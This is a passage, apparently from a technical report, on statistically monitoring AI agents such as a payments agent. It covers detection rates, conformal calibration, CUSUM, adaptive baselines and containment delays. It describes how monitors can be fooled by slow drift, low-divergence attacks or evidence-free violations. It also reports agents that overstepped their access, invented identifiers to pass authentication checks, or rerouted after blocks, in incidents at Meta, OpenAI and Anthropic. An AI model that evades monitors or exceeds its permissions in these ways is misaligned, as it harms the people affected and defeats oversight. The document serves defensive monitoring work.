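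The bound also depends on how the staff chose and reviewed the runs. If they took all 3,000 from a quiet week, the bound applies only to quiet weeks. If they recognise only half of the violations they look at, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent, or 20 a day. It doesn't cover next month's runs if the agent's behaviour changes.

### 48 detections out of 50

To measure the detection rate, the operator needs runs known to contain violations. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on 48 of 50 such runs, or 96 per cent. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 86 to 99.5 per cent. A monitor with a true detection rate at the lower end would have a 2.5 per cent chance of detecting 48 or more of the 50 violating runs, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of detecting 48 or fewer.

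The payments agent commits 730 violations a year. The monitor would miss about 100 of them if its true detection rate were at the lower end of the interval, and about 4 if it were at the upper end.

A larger test would narrow the interval. With 480 detections out of 500, it would run from about 94 to 97.5 per cent. But violations are so scarce that staff would have to review about 250,000 randomly chosen runs to find 50, which would cost €5 million at €20 a review. They can't save money by collecting violations from the monitor's own alarms, because that sample would leave out every violation the monitor missed.

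Checking a sample of runs that raised no alarm doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the monitor catches 1.9 violations a day, and staff find no violations in 3,000 randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm. Such runs could still contain almost 10 violations a day, so the monitor's detection rate could be as low as 16 per cent.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because compliant runs are plentiful. If 30 of 3,000 compliant runs raise an alarm, the 95 per cent interval is narrow, at 0.7 to 1.4 per cent.

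Operators can stage violations instead of waiting for real ones. Staff might plant instructions in fake invoices, or cancel an order and see whether the agent pays for it anyway. The interval then applies only to the kinds of violation they staged. Suppose the monitor catches 96 per cent of staged violations, but half of the real ones are duplicate payments, which it can't detect and staff didn't stage. It would then catch only about half of the real violations. Staging more violations of the same kinds would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

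### Conformal calibration

An operator can also set the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays within a chosen limit, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The method is called conformal calibration:

1. Choose the permitted false-alarm rate, $\alpha$.
2. Take $n$ compliant runs that played no part in building the baseline, and compute their anomaly scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
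4. Set the threshold to the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm when a new run scores above the threshold.

With 999 runs and a limit of 1 per cent, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

The method assumes that the 999 runs and a new compliant run are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new run's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it is in the top 10, which has a probability of 1 per cent. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

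The argument holds even if the score is poor. A monitor that scored every run at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent after calibration, but it would detect only 1 per cent of violations.

Very low false-alarm rates require many calibration runs. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the monitor may raise an alarm for at most one of every 100,000 places in the ranking, so the ranking must have at least 100,000 places. The new run takes one of them, so the operator needs at least 99,999 calibration runs. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than $n$, and the monitor can meet the limit only by never raising an alarm.

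The payments agent produces that many runs in ten days, but the threshold would then be the single highest score among them. Those ten days contain about 20 violations. If reviewers fail to remove one with a very high score, its score may become the threshold, and the monitor will miss every violation that doesn't score higher.

### What the average hides

The 1 per cent limit is an average over calibration samples and over the agent's later runs, which statisticians call marginal validity. An operator whose 999 calibration runs happen to be more ordinary than usual will set the threshold too low. If runs are independent, 95 per cent of calibrations will give a false-alarm rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

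A false-alarm rate averaged over all contexts can hide large differences between them. If month-end runs make up 1 per cent of all compliant runs, a monitor could flag every one of them and no others and still have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Conditional validity would require the limit on false alarms to hold within each context, including month-end runs.

An operator can limit the false-alarm rate within each of a few broad groups of contexts by calibrating the monitor separately for each group. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 compliant runs per group. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 contexts, and calibrating for each would require more than 100,000 runs, even if they were spread evenly. Collecting 99 compliant runs for a context that occurs every other day would take over six months. If a context means everything the model receives, the same context may never occur twice.

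Exchangeability also fails if the agent or its tasks change after calibration, for example when the provider updates the model. A calibration on ordinary data may not hold if an adversary can influence the scores.

### A certificate for missed violations

Calibrating on compliant runs limits false alarms but not missed violations. Ray instead calibrates on violations, to certify a gate that relies on a fallible judge. The operator scores a set of known violations and chooses a threshold that lets no more than a permitted share of them through. The gate's average miss rate then stays within that limit, whatever the distribution of scores, provided the known violations are exchangeable with those the agent will attempt in use, which may well not be true of staged violations.

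For a run of $H$ calls, Ray sets the permitted miss rate per violating call at $\delta/H$. The probability that at least one violation gets through can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual calls, so it is at most $\delta$, even if the judge's errors are related.

For a run of 20 calls and a $\delta$ of 1 per cent, the gate may miss only 0.05 per cent of violations. By the same counting argument as before, the operator needs at least 1,999 known violations. At two violations a day, the payments agent would take almost three years to produce that many, even if the company recognised every one.

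Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole runs and doesn't divide the limit by the number of calls. It needs only 99 reviewed runs for a target of 1 per cent unsafe runs, but that target is useless for the payments agent. Only 1 run in 5,000 contains a violation, so a gate that allowed everything would meet the target. A target of 1 in 100,000, which allows one unsafe run every ten days on average, needs at least 99,999 reviewed runs.

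If there are too few known violations, the operator can still satisfy the certificate by blocking everything, which misses no violations. This happened in Ray's test, in which 23 judges scored 132 short instructions, 35 of them attackers' goals. With a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the calibration procedure set the gate to block everything for every judge.

The small sample explains this result. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, so each half would have held 17 or 18 violations. A 5 per cent limit needs at least 19, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

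A judge built on the small model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations when the limit on missed violations was 10 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions. When the limit was 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent. The upper bound on that figure was 26.4 per cent, so the test couldn't confirm that the judge met the limit.

### When blocking changes what comes next

The violations used for calibration must also resemble those the agent attempts while the gate is running. A blocked agent may try another route, so records of the agent running without a gate may not be representative. Ray proves that no analysis of such records alone can fully correct for this.

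The proof uses Ray's two systems that behave alike until a gate blocks them. Suppose each system proposes two actions, the first of which is a violation 10 per cent of the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate blocks the first action, system A then proposes a harmless action, but system B proposes a violation half the time.

To stop every violation, the gate must always block the first action of system A and the first two actions of system B. It then blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run for A and 1.4 for B.

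A gate can also do better if it accounts for what it has already blocked. Ray analysed an invented two-step agent that may retry after a block, and calculated the lowest intervention cost at which the risk stays within 5 per cent. The cost was 0.551 for a gate that used the whole history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

### Small probabilities over many calls

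Like false alarms, missed violations add up over the calls in a run. If each of 20 calls has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of letting a violation through, the probability of at least one in the run is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.02$$

At 10,000 runs a day, that would affect about 200 runs. If the calls are not independent, the probability per run could be from 0.1 per cent (if the failures always occur together) to 2 per cent (if they never do).

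The chance of at least one missed violation also grows over many runs. The payments monitor misses an average of 0.1 violations a day. If these misses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent in a day and 95 per cent in 30 days.

### Predicting a violation during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk in the rest of a run while there is still time to act. The monitor uses probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a random process ever reaches a forbidden state.

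Experts choose yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. For each pair of states, software counts how often one followed the other in recorded runs, and converts the counts into probabilities. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off has a probability of 31/184, or about 17 per cent, of turning it on next. The software can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that transitions missing from the records don't get a probability of zero.

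The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability $u_s$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ satisfies

$$u_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,u_{s'}$$

where $u$ is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for states in which the task has ended safely.

For the payments agent, the current state might be "bank details changed but not confirmed". Suppose that in past runs, the agent's next step from this state was to confirm the details 90 per cent of the time, to look something up and stay in the same state 8 per cent of the time, and to pay without confirmation 2 per cent of the time. If payments are always safe after confirmation, the probability $u$ of an eventual unsafe payment satisfies $u = 0.02 + 0.08u$, so $u$ is about 2.2 per cent. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe, here 97.8 per cent, falls below a threshold.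 It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
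| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe outcomes by about two-thirds and preserved 80 per cent of completed tasks. The strictest stopping rule reduced unsafe outcomes further, but under that rule about 87 per cent of tasks appear to have ended with neither harm nor success.

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. At 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent. The longer warning time is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can predict violations, since a monitor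 that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would also warn well in advance.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the safety probability predicted by the learned chain is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario. Their results show that the monitor can be useful with little data, but the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors tested, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

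An error of 10 percentage points would also be far too large for the payments agent, because only 0.02 per cent of its runs contain a violation.

More data would not correct a poor choice of states. If an invoice contains a planted instruction and none of the chosen facts records it, the chain assigns that run the same risk as an ordinary one. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain but not the error of treating the agent as a Markov chain. The chain also comes from runs recorded before deployment, so it may mispredict what the agent does after a warning.

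### Bounding risk without assuming independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a monitor that doesn't require a model of how the agent behaves. The monitor intercepts a proposed tool call and calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a rule, given what the agent has already done. If the bound exceeds a limit, the monitor blocks the call. In the terms used here, it is a gate, but one that works with probabilities.

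In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside supplier. A classifier puts the probability of sensitive data at 90 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time.

If these events were independent, the probability that sensitive data from A survived redaction would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of a leak from either file would be

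$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$$

But the events may be related. The tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, which would raise A's risk to 10 per cent. File B might be sensitive only when the redaction of A succeeds, so the two risks would never overlap. The worst case is therefore 10 + 20 = 30 per cent. A monitor that blocks at 30 per cent would stop the email if it used this figure, but not if it treated the events as independent.

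The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, so the true probability could still be 10 per cent.

The exact calculation considers every way the events could be related, and its size doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It may include combinations that could never occur, so its answer can be too high but never too low, which is what they mean by a sound bound.

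They tested the method on command-line tasks and other recorded agent runs, leaving out those too large for the exact calculation. At risk limits of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98 per cent of the actions it blocked did exceed it. A simulation that assumed independence missed between 8 and 40 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. The faster calculation took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

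These figures come from comparing one calculation with another. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random and didn't measure whether sensitive data would have leaked. The perfect detection follows from the proof, so the test mainly shows that the bound is quick to compute and close to the exact answer on small problems.

The bound is only as reliable as its inputs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend estimating a tool's failure rate from trials and using the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. For a redaction tool that failed in 2 of 50 trials, this means using a rate of 12 per cent instead of the observed 4 per cent. But each Clopper-Pearson bound has only 95 per cent confidence, so if a calculation uses three of them, the probability that all three hold may be as low as 85 per cent.

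The method also assumes that attackers can't influence the failure rates and that someone has described how each tool passes on sensitive data. That description is easy to write for a tool that copies files but may be impossible to prepare for a script that the agent writes during the run.

In long runs, the worst-case bound can become too high to be useful. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5 per cent chance of containing sensitive data, the bound is 100 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the risks are independent. The monitor would then block the email whatever the limit. Information about how the risks are related can lower the bound. For example, if all 20 files are copies of the same document, the risk is only 5 per cent.

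### What a probability bound is worth

If its assumptions hold, a bound on the probability of a forbidden event guarantees a limit on the event's rate, though the event can still happen. The bound limits the risk of every action to which the operator applies it, including actions unlike any in past records.

Such bounds can also be added, because the expected number of violations in a set of actions is at most the sum of the actions' individual bounds, even if the errors are related. If the payments agent proposes 1,000 emails a month and the gate blocks any email whose risk could exceed 0.5 per cent, the company can expect an average of at most five leaks a month and decide whether it can accept that. An anomaly score of 3.5 standard deviations can't support such a decision because it doesn't correspond to any particular number of leaks.

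If even one leak is unacceptable, the company needs a control that makes leaks impossible, such as removing the agent's access to the data.

There is little evidence on how well probabilistic methods work for agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found only one probabilistic monitor, ProbGuard. The review considers monitoring during a run the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but notes that the guarantees from such monitoring cover only single actions or short sequences. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main findings. A repeat search found ten relevant studies that the original search had missed, so the review's collection is incomplete.

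A bound also applies only to the rule as written. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96 per cent of the translations were valid in form, but only about 25 per cent had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a monitor that enforces a mistranslated rule can report a low risk for an action the company meant to forbid.

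Even a correct bound for each action may give little assurance about the task as a whole. In one reviewed study that tested agents on transactions with users, a gate blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and others found different unsafe routes after being blocked.

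## How long it takes to detect and contain a deviation

A violation counts towards a 95 per cent detection rate even if the alarm comes after the money has gone. The operator therefore also needs to know how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm and how long it then takes to stop the agent. If the payments agent works evenly around the clock, it makes about 7 runs and 140 tool calls a minute, so it makes about 70 more runs for every ten minutes of delay.

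### Where the time goes

The delay between the start of a violation and the end of the agent's access has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{evidence}} + T_{\text{processing}} + T_{\text{review}} + T_{\text{containment}}$$

Evidence takes time to build up because one slightly unusual action proves little. A single email that sends suppliers' bank details to an outsider may be enough to raise an alarm, but a small rise in the amounts the agent pays shows only over many payments. Until then, nobody suspects the agent and it keeps all its permissions.

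The logs then have to reach the monitor, and software has to score them. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that does this asynchronously, while the agent keeps working. This avoids slowing the agent down, but the agent can finish its run before the verdict arrives. Google Cloud describes the results as "near real-time" without giving a figure. Quick statistical detectors select suspicious sessions for a slower analysis, so those sessions go through more steps than ordinary ones. A gate makes the agent wait for a verdict, and the probabilistic gate that Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested would add about five seconds to every run of 20 calls.

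Human review can take much longer. At five minutes each, one person would need eight and a half hours, a full working day, to review the payments monitor's 102 daily alarms. If that person is away from 18:00 on Friday until 9:00 on Monday, an alarm could wait 63 hours, during which the agent makes about 26,000 runs.

The operator can avoid this by pausing the agent until someone has reviewed the alarm. The Indian Express describes such an arrangement by METR, an AI safety research organisation, in which one AI system checks another's proposed action and pauses the test if the action looks harmful. METR found that this can still fail, because an action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or go undetected, and a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Because most alarms are false, most pauses would also interrupt legitimate work.

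Containment means taking away the agent's ability to act. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends automatic isolation "within minutes of detection", because an agent may otherwise keep operating for hours before a person responds. The recommended sequence is to save a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, then block its credentials, then notify the systems that depend on it. Stopping the program without blocking the credentials isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions.

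Saving the copy first preserves evidence, but the agent keeps its access in the meantime. Blocking the credentials also doesn't recall transfers that the bank has already accepted. The recommended minutes start at detection, so they exclude the time needed beforehand to gather and process the evidence. They are a target in a vendor's guidance, and AWS gives no measurements of how often its customers meet it.

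### Adding up weak evidence

A faulty update might make the agent pay new accounts more often without making any single payment look strange. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, detects changes like this by adding up the evidence from many observations. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives it in this form:

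$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $p_0(x_n)$ is the probability of the latest observation under normal behaviour, and $p_1(x_n)$ is its probability under changed behaviour. The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely under changed behaviour and negative if it is more likely under normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum $W_n$ reaches a chosen limit.

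Suppose 5 per cent of payments normally go to new accounts, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 20 per cent. A payment to a new account adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 to the sum, and a payment to a known account subtracts 0.17.

| Payment | Account | Evidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | New | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Known | −0.17 | 1.21 |
| 4 | New | +1.39 | 2.60 |
| 5 | New | +1.39 | 3.99 |

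With a limit of 9.2, the monitor would raise an alarm after seven new accounts in a row, or after a longer stretch with a high share of them.

The reset at zero keeps past good behaviour from delaying the alarm. Without it, 1,000 normal payments would bring the sum down to about −94. After the change, the sum would rise by an average of 0.14 per payment, so it would take about 670 payments just to get back to zero.

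### Lorden's approximation

The average of 0.14 in this example is the relative entropy of the two distributions, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P_1 \| P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x) \ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides on average once the change has happened. For the payments, it is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

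In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden used relative entropy to work out how fast detection can be. He limited false alarms by requiring an average of at least $\gamma$ observations between them. He then looked for the rule with the shortest average delay in the worst case, whenever the change happens and whatever came before it. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately

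$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \| P_0)}$$

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first worst-case theory of change detection, and it showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. To keep false alarms that rare, a detector must collect $\ln \gamma$ units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation supplies $D$ units on average.

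With one false alarm per 10,000 calls, $\ln \gamma$ is 9.21. A change with a divergence of 0.05 then takes about 184 calls to detect, and one with a divergence of 0.5 takes about 18. If a faulty update affects all of the payments agent's runs, the monitor can detect the smaller change in about 80 seconds, because the agent makes 184 calls in that time. But if a planted instruction affects only one run of 20 calls, the run will end long before the monitor can detect the smaller change, and detecting the larger one would leave only about two calls in which to react.

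One false alarm per 10,000 calls means 20 a day for this agent. Reducing that to one every ten days, or one per 2 million calls, would raise the two delays to about 290 and 29 calls. The delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, so cutting false alarms by a factor of 200 makes it only a little over 50% longer. More informative features have a larger effect on the delay, because doubling the divergence halves it.

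Some signals are far more informative than the ones in these examples. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 33 numbers per token to detect when a language model starts making things up, and estimates their divergence at about 3.5. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. This delay is only a rough indication, because the divergence estimate assumes the numbers follow bell curves and the formula is less accurate when false alarms are this frequent.

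### What the formula assumes

In the classical problem, observations are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known one afterwards. But an agent's tool calls depend on each other and on the task. A month-end batch that includes thirty new suppliers gives the payments monitor thirty pieces of evidence with a single innocent cause, and CUSUM adds them up as if they were independent. The monitor will therefore raise false alarms more often than $\gamma$ implies.

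The operator also doesn't know how the agent will behave after a change, and a wrong guess can delay detection. The CUSUM in the example is designed to detect a rise from 5 to 20 per cent in the share of payments going to new accounts. If the share rises only to 10 per cent, the average evidence per payment is 0.1 × 1.386 − 0.9 × 0.172 ≈ −0.016. The sum tends to fall even though the agent is paying new accounts twice as often, so an alarm could take a very long time. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) presents a CUSUM test for a range of possible distributions, but says it can be expected to be slower in general than a test built for the right ones.

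Another assumption is that the change lasts. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) describes the classical problem as having one change at a fixed but unknown time. But an agent may make one forbidden payment and then return to normal, so the sum falls back towards zero before it reaches the limit. An attacker who knows which features the monitor uses can also keep the divergence small by asking for ordinary amounts at ordinary times.

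The same paper assumes that the logarithm is always finite, so no single observation can be conclusive. Agents may be easier to monitor than this assumption implies. If a compliant run never sends bank details to an outside address, one such email is enough to establish a deviation. But in that case the operator could also put the rule in a gate and block the email before it leaves.

### Frozen and adaptive baselines

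All these calculations depend on a stable baseline of normal behaviour, but the company's suppliers, instructions and models keep changing. Legitimate changes raise alarms if the operator freezes the baseline, but if it adapts to new data, a violation may end up counted as normal.

Suppose the payments agent normally makes 500 payments a day to new accounts, with a standard deviation of 20. The monitor raises an alarm when a day's count is more than 60 above the baseline. An adaptive baseline $b$ moves a tenth of the way towards each day's count $x$:

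$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,(x_t - b_t)$$

If the company opens a new branch and the count rises permanently to 600, a frozen baseline raises an alarm nearly every day until someone changes it. The adaptive baseline adjusts, and after about five days the typical count no longer raises an alarm. The same happens if the extra 100 payments a day are fraudulent, so reviewers have about five days to work out what is happening before the alarms mostly stop.

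A gradual violation may go unnoticed with an adaptive baseline. If the number of fraudulent payments rises by 2 a day, the baseline lags the daily count by about 20, well below the margin of 60 that triggers an alarm. After 100 days, the agent is making 200 fraudulent payments a day. Random variation would still push the count over the threshold about once every 40 days, but each alarm would look like a single busy day. With a frozen baseline, the average count would cross the threshold after 30 days and stay above it.

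Baselines that adapt to normal variation produce fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds, which is why AWS recommends them, but they can miss slow changes. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that are never dramatic enough to raise an alarm. He also described agents that gain access to more and more tools without anyone checking whether their original task still justifies that access.

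Operators can reduce the problem by keeping both kinds of baseline. Sharif's draft standard does something similar with its 24-hour and 90-day windows, although a sufficiently slow change would eventually shift the 90-day baseline too. A frozen baseline avoids this weakness because it changes only when someone approves the update, but the reviewer must be able to tell a new branch from a fraud. If the reviewer approves every update out of habit, the frozen baseline will shift just as an adaptive one does.

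Leaving every run that raised an alarm out of the baseline updates doesn't help. If the new branch's payments keep raising alarms, they are never added to the baseline, even though they are normal.

### Detecting a drift before it reaches a limit

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how fast the harm develops. Nagaraj and Lee compare the two for harm that builds up gradually, such as a trading agent whose borrowing creeps towards a limit. Their monitors check the agent at intervals of $\Delta$, and the average detection delay is

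$$\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta \ln(1/\alpha)}{I}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate per check and $I$ is the relative entropy per check. The second term is Lorden's approximation converted into time. The first is there because a change falls, on average, halfway between two checks.

In their worked example, the monitors check every 0.1 seconds, $\alpha$ is 1 in 1,000 and $I$ is 0.2. Detection then takes about 3.5 seconds, and the control needs another 0.05 seconds to take effect. The agent starts 2 units below its limit and drifts towards it at 0.1 units a second, so it would reach the limit in 20 seconds. The control stops it with more than 80 per cent of the margin left. If the monitors checked only every 30 seconds, the formula would give a delay of about 17.5 minutes, and the agent would pass the limit long before then.

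Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection and reaction together must take less time than the drift takes to reach the limit. Random variation can speed up the drift, so the operator also needs some time to spare.

The formula depends on several assumptions, which Nagaraj and Lee state openly:

- A few numbers describe the agent's risk, and they vary around a normal level according to bell curves.
- A violation shifts the averages without changing how widely the numbers vary, and it lasts long enough for the monitors to detect it.
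- The monitors see what the agent attempts, not only what the controls let through. Otherwise a control that suppressed the drift would also hide the evidence of it.
- An attacker may choose the kind of violation that is hardest to detect, so the operator has to use the lowest value of $I$ that an attacker could achieve.

The paper calls its model a deliberate caricature of real agents' data. The model suits a trading position that grows over seconds much better than a payments agent that obeys a planted instruction once, because a single payment has no drift to measure.

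The reaction time in the worked example is also so short that only automatic controls could achieve it. If a person has to approve the intervention and takes four hours, it hardly matters whether detection took 3.5 seconds or 17.5 minutes. An operator in that position gains more by automating containment than by scoring the logs more often.

Some violations produce no evidence. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what those operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting files in a temporary copy to deleting them at the same rate in the main version, $I$ is zero and the delay is infinite, however often the monitors check.

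Adding monitors helps only to a limited extent when their errors are correlated, and the same is true of language-model judges. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of monitors can at most double the information per check, which roughly halves the detection delay.

### What a delay costs

The operator can put a price on slow detection by separating the violations that the monitor misses from those that it catches too late. If there are $n$ violations, the expected loss is

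$$L = n\left[(1-d)\,m + d\,\bigl(h(T) - r(T)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the detection rate and $m$ is the average loss from a missed violation. For a detected violation, $h(T)$ is the harm done before containment at time $T$, and $r(T)$ is the part of that harm the company can reverse. The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms and reviews.

Suppose the agent pays a regular supplier €10,000 for an order that the company has cancelled. If the monitor catches the payment within a day, the supplier returns the money and the company spends €200 on sorting it out. If the monitor misses it, the company loses the full amount. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the expected loss is 0.05 × €10,000 + 0.95 × €200 = €690, of which €500 comes from undetected payments. Detecting the payment in ten minutes rather than ten hours makes little difference, because the supplier would return the money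 in either case.

Now suppose a planted instruction makes the agent send €10,000 to a fraudster who withdraws it at once. Nothing is recoverable by the time the monitor reacts, so $r(T)$ is zero and the expected loss is €10,000 with or without the monitor.

The monitor still helps if the agent would repeat the payment. Suppose the agent sends another €10,000 every ten minutes, and accountants take 24 hours to discover any fraud the monitor misses.

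| Time until containment | Payments made by then | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 3 | €100,500 |
| 4 hours | 24 | €300,000 |
| 24 hours, without a monitor | 144 | €1,440,000 |

When containment takes 25 minutes, €72,000 of the expected loss comes from the 5 per cent chance that the monitor misses the fraud altogether. Even faster containment could save at most the remaining €28,500.

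The operator can also make the payments reversible for a while. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged transfer leaves time between the start of an action and the moment it becomes irreversible. If that interval is longer than detection and reaction together, the action is much like a reversible one. Suppose the bank holds every transfer for 30 minutes. A company that contains the agent within 25 minutes can cancel all three payments, which reduces the expected loss to €72,000. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. But a hold achieves little unless someone or something detects the fraud before the hold ends, so in practice it needs a fast monitor.

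Combining the hold with the daily cap of €50,000 per recipient would help much more. The agent could make at most five payments to the fraudster even if the monitor missed everything, so the expected loss would fall to €2,500.

### Detection timelines from 2026

Incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026 show much longer delays than these examples, although the circumstances differ.

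In March, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an incorrect answer without permission. When the employee followed its advice, engineers gained access to large amounts of company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the exposure lasted more than two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The public accounts don't identify who noticed the exposure.

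The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Meta withdrew the engineers' access and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. However, the engineers would still know anything they had already read. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, said that the agent only answered a question. A monitor that recorded only the agent's actions would therefore have logged an unapproved forum post but not the change that exposed the data, which would have appeared in the employee's records.

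The delay was far longer when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since access |
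|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has an internal record of the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing old records, not through an alarm at the time. The Australian government learned of it only from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch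 any of this."

Faster review by the agency would have made little difference to the total. Its staff took about five and a half days between receiving the email and the shutdown, whereas finding and reporting the incident had taken the preceding 83 days. The agent's activity had probably ended long before, since OpenAI found no sign of continuing access. The agency could still close the weakness and remove the small test file the agent had left on the server, but nobody could undo the agent's reading of non-public files. The harm seems to have been limited, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had also read parts of internal program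 files and settings.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April and reports that Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July after noticing suspicious transcripts, found all three incidents the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident therefore went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened.

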